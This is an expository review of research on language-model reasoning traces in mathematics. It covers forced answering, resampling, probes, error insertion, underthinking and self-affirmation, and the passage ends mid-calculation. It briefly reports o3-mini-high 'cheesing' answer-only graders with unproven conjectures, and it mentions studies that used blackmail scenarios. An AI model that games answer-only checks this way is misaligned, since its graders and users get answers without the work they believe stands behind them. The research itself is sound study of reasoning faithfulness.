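# Reasoning traces of language models on mathematics: repeated wrong answers, self-affirmation and the choice of the final answer

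## What a reasoning trace is and how researchers study one

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. On a mathematics problem, the trace contains plans, calculations and checks, and often several answers. The model writes down a result, goes over it, and writes the same result again or a different one before giving the answer that the user sees. Sometimes the result it repeats is wrong. Researchers want to know how the model gets from the trace to its final answer, and how much the intermediate text contributes to that answer.

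### How a model writes a trace and a reply

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the whole text so far as input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) write in *Thought Anchors* that reasoning models "consume their own output tokens".

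Once a model has written that the answer is 53, the number 53 is part of the input for every later token, just as the question is. The model cannot erase it and can only add more text, which may contradict it. Because the sampling is random, the same model can write different traces for the same question and end with different answers.

One special token opens the trace, and another, the end-of-thinking marker, closes it. Everything after that marker is the reply, which the same network generates with both the question and the trace in its input. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete short example from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. The problem is to find the total number of bolts of fiber in a robe that needs two blue bolts and "half that much" white. The model adds 2 and 1 and gets 3. It then returns to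 the phrase "half that much" three times and gets 3 each time. The reply gives a three-step solution and doesn't show the rereading.

### Training on the submitted answer

Reasoning models owe much of their ability to outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a correct final answer, whatever the trace contains. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the method in its plainest form, for a forerunner of R1 named R1-Zero. The model generates 16 outputs for each question. A simple program compares the answer in each reply with the known correct answer. A further reward goes to outputs that put the trace between the right markers, and no reward depends on the reasoning itself. Each output *i*, with reward *r_i*, then receives a score relative to its group:

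advantage of output *i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose a model is asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Forgetting to subtract the overlap gives 53. Suppose also that 12 of the 16 outputs give 47, 4 give 53, and all of them use the markers properly. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each output that gives 47 then has an advantage of about +0.58, and each that gives 53 has an advantage of about −1.73.

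That number applies to the whole output, including the trace. An output that contains 53 twice before the answer is corrected for the overlap gets the same number as one that goes straight to 47, and so does an output in which two errors happen to cancel. An output with 47 in its trace but 53 in its reply gets no credit for the 47.

Training still shapes the trace indirectly, because it favors the kinds of trace that tend to end in right answers. R1-Zero's outputs grew longer during training, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 went through further stages that acted on the trace directly. DeepSeek-AI rewarded it for keeping to one language and checked the trace and the reply together for harmful content. Neither measure rewarded correct mathematical steps. Many of the smaller models that researchers study are "distilled" from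 R1, meaning they learned by imitating its outputs.

### Candidates and transitions

An invented trace for the counting question might run like this:

1. I need to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5.
2. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5.
3. 33 + 20 = 53, so the answer is 53.
4. Let me check. 100/3 is 33.3, so 33, and 100/5 is 20. Yes, 53.
5. Wait, 15 is a multiple of both, so I counted it twice. The same goes for 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90.
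6. That is 6 numbers, so the answer is 53 − 6 = 47.
7. Try it on 1 to 15: 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, and 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 is seven numbers. Good, 47.

A candidate answer is any value in the trace that the model puts forward as the answer to the question. This trace has four: 53 in steps 3 and 4, and 47 in steps 6 and 7. The numbers 33, 20 and 6 are intermediate results. The last candidate is the model's current answer when the trace ends, here 47. The submitted answer is the one in the reply, and it alone determines the grade. It can differ from the last candidate, because the two are separate pieces of text and nothing forces them to match.

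*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calls the stretch of trace between one candidate answer and the next a reflection, and classifies reflections by how the answer changes. From step 3 to step 4, the answer goes from wrong to the same wrong answer. The check in step 4 recomputes the two counts, which were already right, but not the overlap. The answer then goes from wrong to right between steps 4 and 6, and from right to right between steps 6 and 7. Two other transitions are possible. A model that subtracted the 6 shared numbers twice would go from 53 to a different wrong answer, 41. A model that already had 47 and then took "or" to exclude numbers divisible by both would go from right to wrong, also ending at 41. The paper calls a reflection confirmatory if it leaves the answer unchanged, and these are by far the most common.

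### Extracting candidates with a second model

To count transitions over thousands of traces, somebody or something has to find the candidates. Kang and colleagues gave the job to a second language model, gpt-oss-120b. It reads the problem and the trace, with every line numbered, and lists the lines that present an answer. If the trace is a sequence of lines *s*_1, ..., *s_N*, the result is

Extract = { (*i*, *a_i*) : line *s_i* contains a candidate answer *a_i* }

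The extractor is instructed to identify the quantity to be found, but not to solve the problem. It may do a trivial last step, such as reducing a fraction. A separate program then marks each candidate answer right or wrong.

Human checkers reviewed 426 extracted candidates from 100 traces and accepted 94% of them. They checked only candidates the extractor had found, so this figure doesn't measure how many it missed. However, extractors built with another model and another prompt placed the first candidate at similar points. The larger limitation is that extraction covers only what the model wrote. If the network could already have produced 47 at step 5 but had not written it, the list of candidates would not show this.

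### Forced answering

In forced answering, the researcher cuts the trace at some point and makes the model answer at once. Later work usually credits the idea to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who tested it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* on an older kind of model, with reasoning about four sentences long. They reasoned that if the answer no longer changes as more sentences are included, the model probably wrote those sentences after its conclusion was fixed.

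Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, apply the method after every sentence. They keep the first *i* steps, add the end-of-thinking marker and the opening words of an answer, and record what the model puts next. Call it *A_i*. The sequence *A*_0, *A*_1, ..., *A_n* is the answer trajectory, where *A*_0 is the answer with no reasoning at all. The index of the last switch is

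*t\** = max { *i* : *A_i* differs from *A*_(*i*+1) }

with *t\** = −1 if the answer never changes. For the invented trace the trajectory might be 53, 53, 53, 53, 53, 47, 47, 47. Then *t\** = 4: the last change falls between step 4 and step 5, and everything from step 6 on comes after the answer has settled. The trajectory is one step ahead of the text here, since the trace does not contain 47 until step 6.

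On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues found about three brief flips per trace, in which the forced answer changed and then changed back within a few steps. Because of this noise, they also compute a smoothed trajectory, which switches to a new answer only after that answer has held for several steps in a row.

Forcing an answer interrupts the trace, which gives the model unusual input. The model also computes a little more while it writes the answer, so a correct *A*_5 does not necessarily mean that it had already reached 47 when step 5 ended. Forced answering also fails to detect a good plan that the model has not yet carried out. Bogdan and colleagues give a real example from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a distilled model from 2025. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, not the 20 that five digits at four bits each would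 give, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. At sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to 19. A forced answer at that point does not reflect this decision, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

### Resampling from a point in the trace

Researchers can detect this by resampling. They again cut the trace, but this time they let the model continue reasoning from the cut many times and count how often it reaches each answer. In the 66666 problem, the share of continuations that reached the answer 19 fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13.

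To measure what a single sentence *S_i* contributes, Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, in which the model writes some other sentence *T_i* instead. They set aside the cases where *T_i* means much the same as *S_i*, and compare the final answers:

importance(*S_i*) = D_KL [ *p*(answer without *S_i*, given that *T_i* differs in meaning) ‖ *p*(answer with *S_i*) ]

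D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are the same, so a sentence that doesn't change the distribution of answers has an importance of 0. Suppose 95% of continuations end in 47 and 5% in 53 when the trace keeps the first sentence of step 5, but 60% end in 47 and 40% in 53 without it. The sentence's importance is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05), or about 0.56.

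Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence requires more than 14,000 continuations per trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call thorough resampling potentially prohibitive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Resampling can also understate a remark's importance. If the model leaves out the remark about the overlap at step 5 but makes it two steps later, nearly all continuations still end in 47, so the remark looks unimportant although the right answer depended on it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by resampling again each time the idea comes back, and they count how many rounds it takes to keep it out of the trace.

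### Probes

At every token a network computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one piece of information from them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built one for the correctness of candidates. They split mathematics traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had a second model find the candidate in each piece and mark it right or wrong, and saved the last layer's activations, *e*, at the piece's final token. The probe turns these into a probability that the candidate is correct:

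*p* = σ( ReLU(*e* **W**_1 + **b**_1) **W**_2 + *b*_2 )

Here the **W**s and *b*s are the numbers the probe learns, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. In many cases an even simpler probe without the middle layer was enough.

Other probes predict which answer the model will give. Boppana and colleagues trained theirs on multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. A probe that read the activations at a single token did barely better than chance. Pooling activations over the whole trace up to that point worked, presumably because only some tokens carry information about the answer.

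How well a probe works depends on the data it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on school word problems, using R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It carried over well to harder mathematics problems, scoring 0.80, but scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles, when guessing would score 0.5. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their models often did not use it.

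### Inserting an error

The last method is to plant a mistake in the reasoning and see how the model continues. Lanham and colleagues used a problem in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. They changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%. The model then reached 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%, so its answer evidently depended on the written reasoning.

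von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran the test at scale on nine open-weight reasoning models. They took 600 competition problems that all nine had solved, cut each model's own trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, added a wrong step and sampled eight continuations. If at least five of the eight were right, the model counted as having recovered, and mostly the models did. In the counting example, the planted step might put the multiples of 5 at 25. A model that carries on from there gets 58, or 52 after subtracting the overlap, and a model that recovers gets 47. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a variant in which GPT-5 writes the opening of a trace in a natural tone and stops right after a miscalculation, without any hint that something is wrong.

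Recovery from a planted error is weaker evidence of self-correction than it seems, because the model would not have made that error itself. In scenarios about blackmail and whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences changed the outcome much less than sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced, and that the model often ignored or soon overrode the inserted text. A model may catch a planted error easily and still miss one of its own, so *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tests the two separately, with one set of errors inserted automatically and another taken from a model's own work.

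### Why most evidence comes from open-weight models

Extraction needs the full text of the trace. Forced answering, resampling and error insertion also need a way to make the model continue from a cut or edited trace, and probes need the model's activations. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, offer all of this, but closed models mostly do not. OpenAI did not release the traces of o1, its first reasoning model, and Marjanović and colleagues credit the release of R1, with its traces and weights, for making detailed study possible. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that in September 2026 providers of closed models still typically hid the raw trace and showed only answers or summaries.

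The models that researchers can inspect are therefore mostly weaker than the best ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each solved 97.5% of 80 competition problems in tests by Luo and colleagues, and AI systems now also settle open research questions in mathematics. An error that a distilled 14-billion-parameter model from 2025 makes on a competition problem is poor evidence that Astra would make the same error.

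## How the search for a solution runs in a long trace

On a hard problem, it often isn't clear which method will work, so much of the trace is a search for one. Suppose the question is how many regions eight points on a circle create when every pair is joined by a chord and no three chords cross at the same point. An invented trace might restate the question and then count small cases. One, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The numbers double each time, so the model predicts 128 for eight points. It then counts the regions for six points, gets 31 instead of 32, and drops the pattern.

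Next the model switches method. Each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every chord it crosses. Eight points have 28 chords and 70 crossings, so there are 1 + 28 + 70 = 99 regions. Finally the model tests the formula on its earlier small cases, which gives 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 for five points and 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 for six. Real traces contain the same moves but are longer and less orderly, and the model often returns to an idea it has already examined.

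### The stages of a DeepSeek-R1 trace

Marjanović and colleagues divide R1's traces into four stages. The model first restates the goal, usually ending with a sentence such as "I need to find ...". It then breaks the problem into parts and works through to a first candidate answer, which they call the bloom cycle. Next, it goes through reconstruction cycles, which often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively". In each, it reconsiders something from the first cycle and may reach another candidate. The last stage is a short final decision.

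GPT-4o labeled these stages in 400 traces, 100 of them on mathematics, and the researchers inspected its labels. The first and last stages each took about the same number of tokens across all four kinds of task. The tasks differed mainly in how long the model spent on reconstruction. In mathematics, the bloom cycle was usually the longest and later cycles tended to shrink, but a longer one appeared roughly every five cycles, with a lot of variation.

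The long later cycles usually follow a new approach to its end. The short ones either drop a new idea halfway or go back over an old one, which the paper calls rumination. In one of its examples, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people around a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. R1 first treats the three as a block, which leaves six units around the table. It multiplies the 5! = 120 arrangements of these units by the 3! = 6 orders within the block and correctly gets 720.

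In cycle 2, R1 fixes Pierre's seat and gets 2 × 5! = 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. The trace doesn't identify this error and goes on to question which answer is right. In cycle 13, R1 gets 240 again in much the same way. In cycle 18 it starts on a different formula and abandons it, and in cycle 20 it gets a third answer, 480. R1 has a correct derivation the whole time, but it keeps producing different answers without working out why they disagree.

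To measure rumination, the researchers calculated the share of a trace's five-word sequences that were repeats. This share rose with the difficulty of the problem. They also sampled 50 traces for each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME and sorted them by length. Accuracy rose with length up to a point, then fell. They compared traces for the same problem, so the fall isn't explained just by harder problems having longer traces. Length itself may not be the cause. The paper suggests that in some long traces the model keeps trying a wrong approach until it gives up, and in others it finds the right answer and then wrongly rejects it.

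Not all reasoning models show these stages in their traces. A July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B produced traces much like R1's, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, also from 2025, produced much shorter ones without the cycles of reconsideration. R1's style may also come partly from its training examples, some of which human annotators had corrected.

A systematic search keeps track of the possibilities it has ruled out. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) argues that the models of the time did not search this way. It describes three kinds of failure: steps that the problem doesn't allow, steps that neither lead to the goal nor rule anything out, and mistakes in carrying out a step or judging the current position. According to the paper, performance then falls exponentially as problems become more complex. For example, in a simplified case where a model picks the right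 continuation 95% of the time at each stage, it gets through 10 stages about 60% of the time and 50 stages about 8% of the time.

### What mathematicians found in o3-mini-high's traces

In *Beyond benchmark scores*, a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI, Ho, Denain and Glazer asked fourteen mathematicians to analyze 29 raw traces of o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Raw traces of closed models like this one are rarely available to outsiders. The problems came from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Thirteen of the traces ended in a correct answer. OpenAI ran the test and shared only some of the traces, so the share of correct answers is not an estimate of the model's accuracy.

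The mathematicians all found the model extremely knowledgeable. They gave about two thirds of the traces at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results. The model could often find the right theorems even when the problem's author had hidden which techniques to use.

The model's reasoning was informal. One mathematician called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" that looked for easy experiments to help it understand a problem. It also readily did calculations and wrote code, but it tended not to prove what it found. In one trace, it formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it.

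The study calls this "cheesing", which means reaching the answer without the reasoning the problem was meant to require. Guessing 128 from the first five cases of the circle problem would be the same kind of shortcut, but the pattern fails there. FrontierMath grades only the answer, so a lucky conjecture gets full credit. Cheesing occurred in a substantial minority of the correct traces, but in more than half the model solved the problem as intended.

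About 75% of the traces (roughly 22 of 29) contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas. The model would name a formula but write "(…)" in place of the details, and it tried to open web pages that did not exist. Only about seven traces had no hallucinations, so roughly six or more of the 13 correct traces must have contained one.

Only about 18% of the model's wrong solutions were nearly right, including one where it only had to add up a series of values it already had. The mathematicians thought its biggest weakness was a lack of creativity and deep understanding. One reported that it had a few favorite ideas and made no real progress once it had tried them all. Another found it "oddly neurotic about submitting its final answer". In one case it kept rephrasing its statement that it was done, and occasionally expressed doubt and redid some arithmetic.

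The verdict on creativity does not hold for the strongest models of 2026. In May of that year an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) quotes a few lines from its trace. The model writes that the best arrangements of points can always have algebraic coordinates, though perhaps of enormous degree, and that this complexity might be a source of counterexamples. It continues, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Number fields, which extend the rational numbers with roots of polynomials, became the basis of the proof.

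It is hard to say how the model searched before and after that point, because OpenAI published only an abridged version of the trace, which Smithsonian Magazine calls a "rewritten summary". Outsiders therefore cannot count the ideas the model tried and dropped.

### Underthinking

A model can also abandon a good idea too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) called this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Chinese reasoning model, and used another model to split each response into "thoughts" wherever the approach really changed. On the 2024 AIME, wrong responses switched thoughts 418% more often than correct ones and used 225% more tokens.

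Many switches could simply mean that the model had no good ideas. To test this, the researchers gave each thought to two models distilled from R1, along with the problem and the correct answer, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer. If at least one of the two was fully confident, the thought counted as correct. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. The paper turns this into a score:

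underthinking score = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *C_i* / *T_i*)

Here *N* is the number of wrong responses, *T_i* is the length of response *i* in tokens, and *C_i* is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. A response without a correct thought adds zero. In one response, QwQ's first thought identified two equations as ellipses, which could have led to the solution. The model dropped this idea after 411 tokens, produced 24 more thoughts, and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens. That response scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95.

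The 70% figure comes from a lenient test, because a thought that "could lead" to a known answer may still be far from a solution. Hard questions also produce both more switching and more errors, which confounds the comparison between right and wrong responses. *SmartSwitch* (2025) later found that models distilled from R1 also underthink more on harder problems and in wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues also made switching words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each thought. QwQ's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. R1's use of switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Hasty switching therefore seems to explain only a small part of R1's errors, unless the model went on switching without using those words.

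### Dead ends and the steps that build on them

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) removed the effect of difficulty by comparing traces on the same question. They sampled 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They used another model to convert each trace into a graph of its steps and mark the steps in abandoned branches. The failed-step fraction is the share of all steps that are in these branches.

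Among traces on the same question, those with a lower fraction were more often correct, for all ten models and in both subjects. The fraction predicted correctness more consistently than the trace's length or the share of it spent reviewing earlier work. When the researchers sampled 64 traces per problem and picked the one with the lowest fraction, accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose by up to 10%. This alone doesn't show that dead ends cause errors, since a model that finds the right method early will have few of them anyway. Stronger evidence is that accuracy rose substantially when the researchers cut the failed branches out of wrong traces. A failed attempt stays in the model's input after the model abandons it, and apparently continues to influence what comes next.

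Some branches should be abandoned, so cutting every switch would be a mistake. Whether a switch is premature depends on what the model had established before it. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks this with a tree. A language model labels what each step does, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis or ruling one out. An ordinary program then adds the step to the tree at the point it depends on and checks whether a correct solution can still be reached from there.

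In one logic puzzle, Qwen3-8B splits the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it leaves Case 2, although that case could still succeed. In steps 87 and 88 it rederives a result from step 68 in different words, and step 90 contradicts the assumption behind Case 1. The model correctly rules out Case 1 at step 112 and moves on at step 113. A switching word appears at both step 86 and step 113, but only the first switch is a mistake. Across the study, half of the steps flagged as underthinking because of such words left a branch that could no longer succeed. Penalizing these words would therefore discourage justified switches as often as premature ones.

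Comparing failures in the tree shows that underthinking mostly wasted this model's tokens, while unsupported steps led to wrong answers. After leaving a viable branch, the model typically spent about 21% of the trace's tokens elsewhere before returning, if it returned at all. However, the odds of a wrong answer were only 1.07 times as high in traces with such a switch as in others of the same length on the same task. The odds were 2.9 times as high for a derivation that did not follow from the earlier results. The model's own checks caught fewer than a third of these bad derivations, and later steps built on them.

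These results are limited to an 8-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, planning tasks and the 24 Game, in which the player combines numbers to make 24. A program can decide whether a branch is still viable on such tasks, but not for open-ended mathematical proofs. The labels for underthinking were also uncertain, since human experts confirmed only 32% of them, even though they could see the chain of earlier results that the tree recorded for each branch.

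### Which behaviors go with correct answers

Training on final answers makes some of these behaviors much more common. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, asked whether they are also the behaviors that go with correct answers. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters each, on six sets of problems. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviors each trace contained. For each behavior *b* the researchers then computed its "behavioral lift":

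Lift(*b*) = P(correct | *b* present) − P(correct | *b* absent)

Self-correction, hypothesis testing and expressions of uncertainty were far more common in reasoning models than in comparable models without reasoning training. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses, against 3–15% for the other models, and the other two behaviors increased similarly. But in the language-only models, the three behaviors had lifts of +12, +1 and −14 percentage points, where lift is the accuracy of traces with a behavior minus the accuracy of traces without it. The behaviors with the highest lifts were ones that reasoning training had barely changed. One was confidence calibration, in which the certainty a model expresses matches the strength of its reasoning. Traces with it were correct 99.6% of the time, against 20.0% for those without it, a lift of about 80 points.

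A lift like this doesn't show that the behavior causes the result. Suppose a model solves 90% of 100 easy problems and 30% of 100 hard ones, and expresses doubt on 10 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones. If the doubt has no effect, accuracy is 33/90, or 37%, with doubt and 87/110, or 79%, without it. The lift is −42 points only because the model expresses doubt more often on hard problems.

To deal with this, the researchers compared eight traces for each of 250 competition problems, using Qwen3-4B. On the same question, traces with calibrated confidence were correct 31 percentage points more often than traces without it, while expressing uncertainty made almost no difference. The difference for self-correction was nearly as large, at 27 points, so the overall figure of 12 points seems to understate it. The overall figure is lower because self-correction often means that something has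 already gone wrong. Among traces with a detected failure, those with self-correction recovered 39 points more often than those without it.

Even on the same question, a trace that is on the right track can both express justified confidence and end in the right answer, without one causing the other. The labeling may also have inflated the lift for calibration, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labeled whether the model's confidence was justified. The researchers point out that GPT-4o rarely labeled confidence as calibrated when a correct answer came from flawed reasoning. This only partly addresses the problem, because GPT-4o also labeled which reasoning was flawed.

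Another experiment changed the behaviors through the prompt. Qwen3-4B solved 84.8% of a set of 500 competition problems with no special instructions. With a prompt that encouraged calibrated confidence, use of the right mathematical framework and attention to missing information, it solved 90.6%. With a prompt to express doubt at every step, it solved 80.2%. These results fit the ranking by lift, but each prompt changed several things about the trace at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which changes mattered.

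## Self-affirmation: what a model's checking of its own answer achieves

In step 4 of the counting example, the model reviewed its work, wrote "Yes, 53" and kept the wrong answer. This is a self-affirmation, a passage that endorses an earlier conclusion without changing anything.

### How often the answer changes

Kang and colleagues counted how often eight open-weight models from 2025, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, changed their answers on reflection. Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the current answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one.

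These percentages understate the effect of checking. Most first answers were right, so there was often nothing to correct, and a model that has corrected its answer may then confirm the new one several times. Comparing the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer is more informative. Across the eight models, reflection added between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points. Qwen3-8B gained the most, rising from 81.2% to 84.7%, a gain equal to about 19% of its wrong first answers. The May 2025 version of R1 rose from 89.1% to 90.6%, a gain equal to about 14%. These are net figures, because the models also abandoned some correct answers.

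The reflections took between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, and the models checked their answers most on the easiest problems, where checking was least needed. Mistral's Magistral-Small wrote an average of 9.3 candidate answers per trace on the easiest set of problems and 4.0 on the 2025 AIME. On the easiest set, it used about 3,500 tokens to reach its first candidate and another 5,900 after that, over which its accuracy rose from 94% to 97%.

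To see what happens without the reflections, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognize candidate answers and used it to end Qwen3-8B's traces at the first one. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. They then added a second small model that predicted, from the question alone, whether reflection might correct the answer. If so, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate. This version saved 24.5% of the tokens and reached 81.8% accuracy.

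### Suppressing "Wait"

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to remove only the self-affirmations. To find them, they took R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's traces on 500 problems and split them into steps at the blank lines. A larger model then labeled which steps were reflective and which of those affirmed the reasoning before them. On 20 problems, its labels matched the researchers' own 80.6% of the time. It had the most trouble with passages that repeat a conclusion without a phrase like "that's correct".

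Liu and colleagues describe self-affirmations as typically following correct steps, but in one trace they use as an illustration, the model affirms a wrong number. The problem is to count the ways to arrange 3 math books and 5 English books on a shelf with the books of each subject together. The model computes 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds, "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is right, but 6 is the number of possible positions for the block of math books when English books may stand on both sides of it. With the English books also kept together, the two blocks have only 2 possible orders, so the answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. As in the counting example, the check covers the arithmetic but not the overlooked condition.

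Self-affirmations tend to begin with a word to which the model gave a fairly low probability. The researchers returned to the start of various reflective passages, took the eight most probable first words at each point, and let the model continue from each one. When the original passage was a self-affirmation, some continuations checked the work and others moved on. The continuations varied much less in what they did next when the original was another kind of reflection. So a self-affirmation often starts at a point where the model could just as well have continued with the solution or stopped.

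The researchers used this to suppress self-affirmations. Whenever the probability of "wait" was below a threshold, they set it to zero. Suppose the next word is "So" with probability 0.6, "Wait" with 0.25 and something else with 0.15. With a threshold of 0.3, "Wait" drops out and the probability of "So" rises to 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. If "Wait" had a probability of 0.7, it would stay available. For each model, Liu and colleagues highlight the threshold that shortened the output with little or no loss of accuracy:

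| Model | Threshold | Change in length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.9 | −18.7% | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.7 | −14.3% | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.7 | −11.1% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.7 | −9.1% | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | −8.4% | 92.5% | 91.9% |

Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The accuracy figures are also noisy. On the 2024 AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored between 47.1% and 57.1% depending on the threshold, with no clear pattern, so a small loss of accuracy would be hard to detect. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 also remove many reflections that are not self-affirmations. Still, many of the models' hesitant "waits" were evidently unnecessary.

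The researchers also suppressed "wait" while training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for short correct answers. Its outputs became 50.2% shorter, and its accuracy stayed at about 63%. Training with the same reward but without suppression shortened outputs by 29.0% and gave an accuracy of 65.0%.

### Checking a step and checking an answer

A count that starts at the first candidate answer leaves out the checks the model makes before reaching it. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at whole traces from four open-weight models. They used GPT-5 to find the steps in which a model comments on its own reasoning. These steps often made up a third or more of the trace. They include rethinks, in which the model changes its approach, and rechecks, in which it tests a result it already has. About 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

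A human expert labeled 1,000 of these steps and found 428 rechecks that confirmed a result and 54 (about 11% of the rechecks) that corrected one. This rate may vary a lot with the problems and with how researchers select the rechecks. In a separate collection of 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, GPT-5 marked about 30% as having found or corrected an error.

The corrections matter even though they are rare. When Long and colleagues interrupted every recheck in three models by inserting a sentence to make the model move on, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. They then interrupted a recheck only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar rechecks in their collection had been unnecessary. This shortened the traces by 8 to 9%, while average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points. After the inserted sentence "No need to check", the model sometimes started checking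 again at once. It was more likely to move on after a sentence to the effect that the result needed no further checking and that the next step would follow.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, distinguish checks of an intermediate step from checks of a finished answer. They used Gemini models to turn 1,260 traces into graphs that record how each step relates to earlier ones. The traces came from three reasoning models and two ordinary language models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debate questions. Checks of intermediate steps were about three times as frequent as checks of the answer (19.1 against 6.1 per trace).

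The step checks also corrected errors. Of the steps that a model explicitly corrected, 64% were already valid, but the share of valid steps rose to 84% after correction. The corrected versions also contributed to a correct final answer more often than the originals, in 20% of cases compared with 5%.

This is compatible with the finding that most rechecks only confirm, because the 64% and 84% describe only the cases where the model changed something. If 5–15% of 19 step checks led to a correction, there would be one to three corrections per trace, though this estimate is rough because the two studies define checks differently. It suggests that checking after the first answer achieves so little partly because the model has already corrected some mistakes. If the model fixes a mistake before giving its first candidate answer, Kang and colleagues count that answer as correct.

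A reasoning model's approval of a step is also some evidence that the step is correct. In mathematics and science, 78.1% of the steps that a model approved of were correct, compared with 66.2% of those about which it expressed uncertainty and 45.6% of those it criticized. Among the reasoning models' wrong steps, 79.6% played no part in the final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one.

Language models did nearly all the labeling for these figures, and finding the connections between steps was the hardest part. The best labeler scored 0.65 against human annotations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

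### How much an approval is worth

The value of an approval depends on how often the check also approves wrong answers. As an invented example, suppose 70% of a model's first answers are right, and its check approves 98% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an approved answer is right is

P(right | approved) = (0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.686 / 0.956 ≈ 0.72

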